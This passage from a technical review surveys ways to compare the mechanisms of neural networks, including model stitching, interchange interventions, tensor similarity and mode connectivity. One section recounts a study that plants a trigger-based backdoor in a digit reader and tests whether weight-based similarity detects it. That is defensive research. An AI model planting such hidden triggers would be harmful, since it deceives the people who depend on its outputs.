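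Each $L$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any reader in the family can achieve. Readers don't have the representation in the first term and do have it in the second. Whether two representations are similar depends on which readers the family includes. Networks A and C are the same for readers that can apply any linear map, because such readers can undo the tripling of one neuron. They differ for readers that can only rotate and rescale the whole representation. The dispute about whether a similarity measure should ignore stretching is therefore about which readers to allow.

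To test the theory, Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image models. They scored representational similarity by how well each layer could reconstruct the other, using the lower of the two scores. They measured functional similarity with model stitching, which passes one network's activations through a trained conversion into another network's later layers. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that the stitched networks kept more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept their accuracy. The experiments covered only image models trained on labelled data, compared only networks of the same broad type, and included no transformers.

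The guarantee and Braun and colleagues' finding that networks can have similar representations without similar functions can both be true, because they use "functional" differently. Almudévar and Ortega ask which answers the best permitted reader could get from a representation, and they point out that the networks' actual readouts need not agree. Braun and colleagues compare the outputs that the networks actually give. The guarantee is also compatible with the two networks that share ten last-digit neurons but disagree about numbers ending in 7. The faulty readout classifies them as even, but a new readout trained on the same activations could learn to classify them as odd.

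The distinction also suggests how to repair the first premise. If researchers train the same kind of readout on two representations and one readout performs better, the representations must differ in what that kind of readout can extract from them. Ding and colleagues' probe tests come close to meeting this condition. Their HANS test and ReSi's prediction tests instead use each network's own outputs, so differences between the readouts can still affect the result.

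The second premise cannot be repaired in the same way, because two representations can support equally good answers and still contain different information. Finding the tens digit with a probe would also not show that the network uses it. To find out which digit the network uses, researchers have to trace the weights, or change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

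## Model stitching: swapping layers between networks

Model stitching tests whether an existing network can use a representation, whereas a probe tests what a newly trained readout can extract from it. Researchers cut two trained networks at some layer and connect the early layers of one (the sender) to the late layers of the other (the receiver) with a small layer called the stitch. They train only the stitch. If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver was on its own, they count the two representations as compatible.

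### The stitching penalty

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure the cost of the swap. Let $f_{\le\ell}$ be the sender's first $\ell$ layers, $g_{>\ell}$ the receiver's layers after layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal L$ the error on the task. Then

$$\text{stitching penalty}=\min_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L\big(g_{>\ell}\circ s\circ f_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathcal L(g)$$

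A penalty of zero or less means the receiver does at least as well with the sender's early layers as with its own. $\mathcal S$ is the set of permitted stitches, usually linear maps. In image networks, a layer's activations form a grid with a list of numbers at each position, and the stitch applies the same linear map at every position.

Networks A and C from the first section show why a stitch is necessary. Feeding C's tripled neuron directly into A's next layer could change the answers. A stitch that divides the neuron's activation by three prevents this, and the penalty is zero despite the low CKA.

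Stitching seemed to measure both function and mechanism. Researchers replace part of a network's internals and measure the change in accuracy, which is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8. Bansal and colleagues also argue that stitching ignores the right differences. Adding 1,000 neurons with random activations lowers a representation's CKA with the original, but a stitch can discard those neurons. Shuffling the positions in the image grid leaves CKA unchanged, but it destroys the spatial layout, which a stitch that treats each position separately cannot restore.

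A powerful stitch could learn to solve the task itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network with random weights as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, which suggested that the stitch could not solve the task alone. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes the same comparison as a way to measure unwanted learning.

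### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the technique in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and called the combined networks "Franken-CNNs". Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with an error rate of 43% on ImageNet. When they replaced its first layer with that of another network, the error stayed at 43%, whether the sender was trained on ImageNet or on Places, a dataset of scene photographs. When they replaced the first five layers, the error rose to 50% with the ImageNet sender and 65% with the Places sender. Without a trained stitch, the error was above 99%. They concluded that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to the task.

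Bansal and colleagues took their stitching results as support for a much stronger claim, that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They call this the "Anna Karenina" scenario. When they stitched pairs of networks that had the same architecture but different seeds, the penalty was at most about three percentage points at every layer. The result also held for networks trained on separate sets of images. Networks trained mostly without labels were compatible with networks trained on labelled images, although for one such pair CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Stitching in early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

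In the same year, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, also stitched networks from different seeds with little loss of accuracy. Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the Anna Karenina scenario. They stitched a network to itself, starting with a stitch that changed nothing, then trained it to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. They presented this as a warning about CKA, but it is equally a warning about stitching, because the receiver can still produce the right answers when a linear stitch gives it quite unusual activations.

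### Distant layers and different cues

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image classifiers with between 10 and 18 layers on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of layers in the sender to every block in the receiver. Accuracy was high whenever the sender's block came at the same relative depth as the receiver's or later, even if the two were far apart. They had expected high accuracy only for blocks at similar depths. Activations from near the end of one network could therefore be fed into an early block of another, pass through most of its layers, and still produce the right answer.

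Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers might keep more detail about the image than researchers had assumed, or the stitch might be "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic activations that happened to work. They compared the stitch's output with the receiver's normal activations, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to decide between the two explanations.

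Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained networks to rely on different cues, as ReSi's shortcut test does. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to classify the digit while the colour varied at random, and another learned to classify the colour while the digit varied at random. They then trained and tested stitches on images in which each digit always had its own colour, so either cue gave the right answer. At all five cut points, the colour network's early layers worked in the digit network, and the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

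The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on greyscale digits, and used only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits.

They also replaced the sender with a random list of numbers for each class, added noise to make many examples, and stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two cuts, 96.6% at the third and 100% at the later ones, compared with the network's usual 76%. In another test, they used a network trained on ImageNet photographs as the sender and one that recognizes birdsong as the receiver. With the cut just before the final classifier, the stitched network sorted ten classes of photographs with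 88% accuracy, while the receiver's accuracy on birdsong was 78%.

The experiments with colour patches, noise and birdsong depart from the usual method, because the stitch learns a task that the receiver was never trained on. The first colour experiment follows the usual method, and it is enough to show that two networks can be fully compatible and rely on different cues. Smith and colleagues also found that stitching still raised accuracy at some layers when they swapped sender and receiver. A negative penalty therefore cannot mean that the sender's representation is better, as Bansal and colleagues thought, because each representation would then be better than the other.

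### How a stitch succeeds

Some algebra shows why random clusters work so well. Suppose that we cut the networks just before the final classifier, and that the sender's activations for ten classes form tight clusters around the averages $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{10}$. If no average is a weighted sum of the others, there is a matrix $M$ such that

$$M\mu_k=t_k\qquad\text{for } k=1,\dots,10$$

whatever targets $t_k$ we choose. We can choose for each $t_k$ an activation that the receiver already classifies as class $k$. The stitched network will then be right about any input that lies close enough to the centre of its cluster, no matter how the sender formed the clusters. When Smith and colleagues spread their random clusters further apart internally, so that they overlapped more, accuracy fell, as this account predicts.

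An accurate classifier usually has such clusters near its last layer, so a successful stitch there may show little more than that the sender was accurate, which was already clear from its outputs.

A stitch can work without preserving the meaning of the clusters. Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and stitched it back together with shifted labels, so that the correct answer for a 0 was "1", for a 1 was "2", and so on. The stitching worked well, especially at later layers, even though the network must represent a 0 and a 1 differently to tell them apart.

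The same thing can happen between the last-digit network and the subtracting network. The subtracting network ends with a 0 or a 1. A stitch can turn every 1 into the last-digit network's normal activation for numbers ending in 7, and every 0 into its activation for numbers ending in 4. The number 13 then reaches the receiver as a number ending in 7, but the answer is still "odd". The penalty is zero for all whole numbers, although the sender has no representation of the last digit.

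Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found direct evidence for the hacking explanation. For each layer of their image classifiers, they trained a detector to separate the layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors could usually distinguish a stitch's output from normal activations, often perfectly. They sometimes could even when the stitch connected a layer to itself and initially changed nothing.

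### Matching the activations directly

Balogh and Jelasity recommend training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's normal activations, a method called direct matching. It uses no labels and minimizes the average distance

$$\big\lVert s(f_{\le\ell}(x))-g_{\le\ell}(x)\big\rVert$$

over the inputs $x$. Researchers can then report either the accuracy of the stitched network or the distance that remains.

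To compare the methods, Balogh and Jelasity trained ten copies of ResNet-18 and ten of a vision transformer. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' check of whether a method matches layers at the same depth in two copies, and added an easier check of whether it rates each layer in a single network as most similar to itself. The table gives the share of correct matches, first for ResNet-18 and then for the transformer.

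| Method | Within one network | Between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 64% / 24% | 35% / 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% / 100% | 66% / 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% / 100% | 93% / 25% |
| CKA | 100% / 100% | 96% / 35% |

The first row counts against ordinary stitching, which often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Direct matching avoids this error, but between copies of the transformer it did little better than guessing when scored by accuracy (chance is about 8%). It did well on tests like those of Ding and colleagues, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98, but those tests use probe accuracy as ground truth, so they don't show whether direct matching tracks mechanism.

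Direct matching can be too strict because it penalizes every difference in the activations, including those that the receiver's later layers ignore. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching ruined accuracy at several layers where a stitch trained on the receiver's outputs worked.

It can also be too lenient. In the odd-and-even example, the stitch best matches the receiver's normal activations for odd numbers by producing their average, with the neurons for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 each at a fifth of full strength. The last-digit network still answers "odd", so accuracy is perfect. The difference shows up only in the remaining distance from the normal activations. If the ten last digits are equally common, the stitch leaves about 89% of the variance in the receiver's activations unexplained.

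### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026, first posted in 2025), Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg trace the false positives to differences in what each network ignores, which ordinary stitching does not test. For example, a network that classifies colour gives a red 3 and a red 8 the same representation, whereas one that classifies digits does not.

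Their method does so in three steps:

1. For each training image $x$, start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for $x$. Call the result $x'$.
2. Train the stitch on the new images, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the receiver also responds to $x'$ as it does to $x$, the stitch learns the right connection. Otherwise, the stitch learns from misleading targets and does badly on ordinary images.

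Athanasiadis and colleagues used a receiver trained on CIFAR-10 and four senders: the receiver itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network trained mostly without labels, and one trained on images with added pixels whose colour gave away the class. With both ordinary stitching and direct matching, all four agreed closely with the receiver at deep layers. With the new method, agreement dropped more sharply for each sender in the order listed, and the network that relied on coloured pixels quickly fell to chance. Even the copy from another seed lost more agreement than the receiver stitched to itself, which counts against the claim that separate runs learn essentially equivalent representations.

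The new method also made the stitch less likely to use cues that neither network had learned. Earlier stitching experiments had suggested that ordinary networks are similar to networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause errors. Invariance-aware stitching showed clear differences between the two kinds, and showed that the resistant networks were more like one another.

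These are real improvements, but the main test was fairly easy. The network that relied on coloured pixels was barely better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so it could have been identified from its outputs alone. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of similarity to check their results against, and that they studied only image classifiers.

The method is also weakest where outputs are least informative. Suppose two networks give the same output for every possible input, including noise. If the sender has exactly the same activations for $x$ and $x'$, it gives both the same output, and so does the receiver. When the target is the receiver's output, training on $x'$ is therefore the same as ordinary stitching on $x$. For example, the subtracting network has the same activations for 13 and 27 at its last step, and the last-digit network outputs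 "odd" for both, so the stitch passes.

### What a successful stitch still shows

A successful stitch shows that the sender's activations contain enough information for the task and that a simple map can convert them into a form the receiver can use. This is useful to engineers who want to build a network from existing parts, and it can support comparisons between senders. For example, AlexNet lost more accuracy with five layers trained on Places than with five trained on ImageNet, which is some evidence that the Places layers carried less of the information needed for ImageNet.

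How much more a successful stitch shows depends on where the networks are cut. Near the end of a network, clusters may explain the success. Near the start, even random layers sometimes stitch well, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest this is because the stitch can easily undo what those layers did. Success in the middle is harder to explain in these ways, although the colour patches worked there too. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a map that would have worked. Csiszárik and colleagues found that some random starting points led to poor stitches while others led to good ones.

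Restricting the stitch makes success more informative. Csiszárik and colleagues found that, on later layers, the best rotation was about as accurate as the best unrestricted linear map from direct matching. A successful stitch that only reordered neurons would be even stronger evidence, but they note that reordering is not enough to match separately trained networks.

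## Testing for the same mechanism by intervention and from the weights

A stitch replaces all of a layer's activations. A more precise test replaces only those that may hold one intermediate result and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

### Replacing a partial sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three whole numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each from 0 to 9. A person might add $a$ and $b$ and then add $c$. The network may do the same, with one group of neurons, $L_1$, holding $a+b$ and another, $L_2$, holding $c$.

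To test this, researchers run the network on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at $L_1$. They then run it on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at $L_1$ with the recorded ones before the later layers use them. If $L_1$ holds $a+b$, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12, which is wrong for both inputs. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention.

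A single swap is weak evidence that $L_1$ holds $a+b$. Each number in this source is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base, so the output would also be 12 if $L_1$ held $a+c$ or $b+c$. With a source of (4, 6, 9), each of the three sums would give a different output.

| What $L_1$ holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $a+b$ | 12 | 13 |
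| $a+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 19 |

Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, which here means a million swaps. If it does, and the corresponding test for $L_2$ succeeds too, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means every intervention on the algorithm's intermediate values has an equivalent intervention on the network.

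Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the share of swaps that they pass. This is the interchange-intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\text{network's output after swap } i=\text{algorithm's output after swap } i\}$$

Unlike a probe, the test also shows whether the later layers use the value. If they did not use $L_1$, the swap would leave the output at 6.

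Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are logically related, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm they proposed compares the sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results in a tree. A network based on BERT partly followed this structure, while an LSTM, an older type of network, showed no sign of it. But the BERT network was 88% accurate and the LSTM only 46%, so the difference between them was already clear from their outputs.

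A hypothesis can also fit only part of what a network does. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this with a small version of GPT-2 trained to add three numbers. It tests five hypotheses at different layers: that the network has added nothing yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers.

An intermediate value may also be spread over many neurons that hold other information. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a distributed version of the test for this case. Researchers apply a reversible transformation to the activations, swap some of the transformed values and then reverse the transformation. The transformation is usually a rotation trained to make the swaps succeed.

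### Swapping values between two networks

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends the test to two networks. The method learns a rotation for each network, with a scaling factor, so that a few of the rotated coordinates hold the information that affects behaviour. It then moves those coordinates from one network to the other. If both layers have the same width, the new activations in network 1 are

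$$h_1'=Q_1^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_1h_1+D\,Q_2h_2\big)$$

$h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two networks' activations on different inputs, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the scaled rotations. The matrix $D$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, and $I-D$ does the opposite. Network 1 then continues from $h_1'$. Grant repeats the swap in the other direction and within each network, and reports the lowest accuracy of any direction.

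In the main experiments, a network saw up to 20 items followed by a signal, and had to produce one response for each item. All the networks were more than 99.99% accurate. Two GRUs, recurrent networks that pass a running state from each step to the next, could successfully exchange hidden states despite having different seeds. A GRU and a transformer could not, although CKA and RSA suggested that their hidden states were more alike than those of the two GRUs. Earlier research helps explain the failure by showing that the transformer recomputes the count at every step, so changing its activations at a single step does not have the same effect as changing the GRU's running state.

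This is good evidence that an intervention can reveal different mechanisms in networks whose answers nearly always agree. Model Alignment Search is also a harder test to pass than stitching. Between two GRUs, a stitch that transferred only two dimensions was almost perfect, whereas Model Alignment Search needed about four. The stitch needs only one suitable state for each answer, and it can use parts of the sending network's activations that the network does not use.

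Researchers can restrict the swap to a particular value. Grant, for example, trained GRUs to count, to count and round to the nearest multiple of 3, or to count and take the remainder after division by 4. Each kind of network had a single internal value for the number of items, but the three kinds encoded that number differently, and swaps between kinds worked less well.

Grant also fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model to be toxic or nontoxic. The toxic copies aligned better with one another than with the nontoxic ones, but the nontoxic copies' alignment did not differ significantly between the two groups. The method does not guarantee that a swap moves only the relevant information.

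### Shared invariances

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines sameness by the input features that two networks rely on. A network is invariant to a feature, such as the background of a photograph, if randomly changing that feature does not increase the network's loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same features.

The definition led them to a connection with the networks' weights. Suppose two networks have the same architecture and weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The straight path between them consists of the networks with weights

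$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_1+t\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

There is a barrier if the loss at some point on the path exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Lubana and colleagues argue that if a barrier remains after allowing for symmetries such as the order of the neurons, the networks must have different invariances. However, the absence of a barrier does not prove that two networks are similar.

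Researchers trained one ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on images with a small box whose position indicated the class. When they moved the box at random, the second network's accuracy fell sharply and the first's did not change. No straight low-loss path connected the two networks, even after the researchers reordered the neurons, but they easily found curved low-loss paths. A curved low-loss path between two networks is therefore not enough to show that they rely on the same features.

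Lubana and colleagues applied this result to fine-tuning, which often leaves a network connected to its original weights by a straight low-loss path. They found that a network that relies on a misleading cue can keep relying on it after ordinary fine-tuning on images without the cue. They developed a fine-tuning method that creates a loss barrier between the old weights and the new ones, and it worked better on their artificial datasets.

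The test requires researchers to know which features might matter and to be able to change each one separately, which is easy with added boxes and much harder with ordinary text. A more basic problem is that the definition depends only on outputs, so it describes which features a network uses but not how it uses them. Two networks that compute the same function have the same loss on every altered input, and therefore the same invariances. The last-digit network and the subtracting network thus count as mechanistically similar.

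### Equivalence without an explanation

The causal abstraction test needs a proposed algorithm, and for most tasks nobody has one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to establish whether two networks follow the same algorithm without identifying it. They define an implementation of an algorithm as any network that the algorithm correctly describes. They call two algorithms equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other, or nearly so in the approximate version.

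Nobody can list all the implementations, so their procedure, called Congruity, samples some:

1. For each network, find the components that have no effect on its behaviour in the task.
2. Change or remove some of these to create variants, which should still follow the same algorithm.
3. Compare the representations of the variants, using how well a linear map can convert one representation into the other.

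If the two networks follow the same algorithm, a variant should be closer to another variant of the same network only about half the time. If they follow different algorithms, it should almost always be closer. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons in which it is closer. Then

$$\text{congruity}=1-|2p-1|$$

The score is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 0 when $p$ is 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

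The ReSi benchmark leaves out this case, in which researchers know that networks work differently even though they behave nearly alike. However, all 100 networks for each algorithm descended from one handwritten original so, like the fine-tuned copies of BERT, they may have resembled one another partly because of their shared origin.

The next test used released language models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share one circuit for this task and that models in the Pythia family share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also have similar designs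 and training, so the score might reflect those similarities more than a shared algorithm. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly congruent with GPT-2 models.

Sun and Toneva prove bounds that relate their definition to the similarity of representations. The upper bound becomes loose when an algorithm is described so coarsely that very different circuits count as implementations of it. The procedure also requires knowing which components are irrelevant, and researchers usually establish that by removing components and observing the output. The size of the changes in the second step must matter too, because very small changes would make a network's own variants almost identical and very large ones could hide a real difference between the networks.

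### Comparing functions through the weights

Congruity still relies on a sample of inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid sampling by using networks that multiply numbers where ordinary networks apply a function such as ReLU. A layer of this kind computes

$$y=D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big)$$

where $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The output is a polynomial in the inputs. Two polynomials give the same output for every input only if their coefficients match, so comparing the coefficients also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

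Their score, tensor similarity, is a cosine between the two networks' coefficients. In the version used for the experiments, it equals

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert A(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert B(x)\rVert^2}}$$

where $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ are the networks' outputs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random inputs from a normal distribution. The weights determine this average exactly, so the calculation requires no data. The score is 1 only if the two networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor.

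Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the score on a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a network's answer when a trigger appears. They trained a network to read house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to some of the images and labelling those images "9". The network then answered "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, but was still 81% accurate on ordinary test images. The table shows how clearly each measure separated versions of the network saved before and after the backdoor was added. Each figure is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

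| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights compared directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it required knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge, and the change could also be traced to the answer "9".

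The score also tracked changes during training in a network for modular addition and in a two-layer language model. These experiments compared saved versions from a single training run, so they provide little evidence about networks trained from different seeds. The method does not apply to most current networks, which are not multilinear, though Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that multilinear networks can perform about as well as standard ones. Two networks with a score just below 1 could still differ on photographs, because the score reflects agreement on random inputs, which look more like static.

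Tensor similarity does not distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same function. Suppose one network has a single hidden neuron that multiplies $x_1+x_2$ by $x_1-x_2$, and another squares $x_1$ and $x_2$ in separate neurons and subtracts the second square from the first. Both compute $x_1^2-x_2^2$, so their tensor similarity is 1, although their intermediate results are different. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues designed the score not to depend on how a computation is divided among neurons. The score establishes behavioural equivalence on all possible inputs.

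### Many explanations for one network

Comparing the mechanisms of two networks is easier if each network has one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true of networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

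They first looked for circuits that gave the right answers without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value was consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

A made-up neuron shows how this can happen. If its activation is the sum of the two inputs, it is 0, 1 or 2. Counting anything above 0.5 as "on" makes the neuron an OR gate, and counting anything above 1.5 as "on" makes it an AND gate. Some readings can be ruled out because later neurons could not compute the answer from them, but many combinations can remain.

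Méloux and colleagues also started from proposed algorithms and looked for them in the network. One algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1", then combines them with AND. The other computes "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", then combines them with OR. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network's neurons with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

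Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match.

These counts overstate the number of different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. Their finding still makes networks harder to compare. If two networks each have thousands of valid explanations, finding one that fits both is weak evidence that they work alike. Finding a different explanation for each is also weak evidence that they work differently, and the rival accounts of the permutation networks are a larger example of this problem.

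One pragmatic reply is that an explanation may be good enough if it lets researchers predict and control a network, even if other explanations would work equally well. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but it does not help much with universality. To claim that two networks share a mechanism, researchers need a way to choose among the explanations of each network, or a comparison that does not depend on the choice.

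Stricter criteria might reduce the number of explanations that qualify. Researchers could prefer the smallest circuit, but simplicity did not single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, including those outside the circuit, and in combining several kinds of evidence.

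It is also unclear how far the results apply to large networks. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a large model that performs many tasks might also have fewer. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Maps that can find any algorithm

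The distributed version of the intervention test has a further problem, because a sufficiently flexible transformation can do the work that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
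2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's intermediate values.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, an unrestricted map can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself. The third assumption lets it set the activations after a swap so that the later layers give the predicted answer. The map then passes every test, even if the network computes none of those intermediate values.

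This also happened in experiments, including some where the network could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible but reversible network as the map. On a task of comparing two pairs of inputs, the map reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy in networks with random weights. They also tried indirect object identification with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. The map matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

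The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Grant, like Sun and Toneva, uses rotations or other linear maps, so the proof does not apply directly to their methods. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after full training, and its score followed the model's own performance more closely than the flexible map's did. This suggests that the linear map was detecting something the model had learned. But linear maps can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that some networks store information this way. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results more convincing but could not formally justify the preference. They also note that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map itself may also have learned part of the task.

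Another safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy was low. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn one from limited data that works on new cases. Researchers can also repeat the search on an untrained network, as Bansal and colleagues did for stitching, and discount whatever accuracy the map achieves there.

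### Scoring interventions by outputs

Even with a simple map, researchers score interchange interventions by the network's final output, so they are still comparing outputs, though under conditions that no ordinary input would produce. These comparisons can be very informative, as the swaps between the GRU and the transformer were, but they are less informative when many algorithms predict the same output.

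For example, suppose a researcher suspects that the subtracting network uses the last digit. The researcher runs it on 12 but replaces its starting value with the one from 47. Under the last-digit algorithm, the answer should be "odd", because the new last digit is 7. The network does answer "odd", but it does so by repeatedly subtracting 2 from 47. Every such swap succeeds, so the last-digit algorithm has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% even though the network does not follow it.

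Checking the next internal state as well as the final answer would expose the mistake. After the swap, the subtracting network's value goes from 47 to 45, a step that is not in the last-digit algorithm.

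## Whether hard tasks leave only one solution

The best argument for inferring mechanism from behaviour is that if a task is hard enough, perhaps every network that succeeds has to work in much the same way. Strong performance would then be evidence about mechanism. Many procedures can tell odd numbers from even ones, so two networks can do it differently, but far fewer procedures can recognize a dog in any pose and any light. The argument is compatible with many mechanisms being possible in principle, but it requires that training can reach only a few of them.

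### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this idea the contravariance principle: for networks of a fixed size, the harder the task, the less its solutions differ from one another. The principle would explain why networks trained only to recognize objects develop activations that resemble those in the visual parts of the brain. It also implies that experimenters should prefer complex, natural tasks to simplified ones, which have too many easy solutions. On this view, the variety among small networks trained on arithmetic is expected and is weak evidence about large language models.

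A little probability makes the argument more precise. Suppose that successful training runs arrive at mechanism $i$ with probability $p_i$. Two independent runs then share a mechanism with probability

$$P(\text{same})=\sum_i p_i^2$$

If 100 mechanisms are equally likely, two independently trained networks have a 1% chance of sharing one. With two equally likely mechanisms the chance is 50%, and if training finds one of the two 90% of the time, it is 82%. So the argument requires training to favour one mechanism heavily, which is a separate question from how many mechanisms exist. If it does, two networks that both solve the task probably share a mechanism, and we can conclude this without comparing their answers.

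Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, gave three related reasons to expect networks to develop similar representations:

- **Task generality:** fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.
- **Capacity:** if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to find it.
- **Simplicity:** training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks.

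Their conclusion concerns representations, so an argument about mechanisms needs a further step. Unlike Cao and Yamins, they also do not hold network size fixed. A larger network can implement more solutions as well as better ones, so the capacity argument works only if the preference for simple solutions outweighs the increase in possible solutions.

The combined argument has four premises, which need different evidence.

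| Premise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Harder or broader tasks leave fewer mechanisms that succeed | Successful networks compared as the task changes and the architecture stays the same |
| Larger networks are more likely to find the same mechanism | Networks of several sizes compared on one task |
| Training prefers the simplest mechanism | Many independent runs, and a definition of "simple" chosen in advance |
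| Networks that agree have solved the hard task, and not an easier one that resembles it | Tests on unfamiliar inputs |

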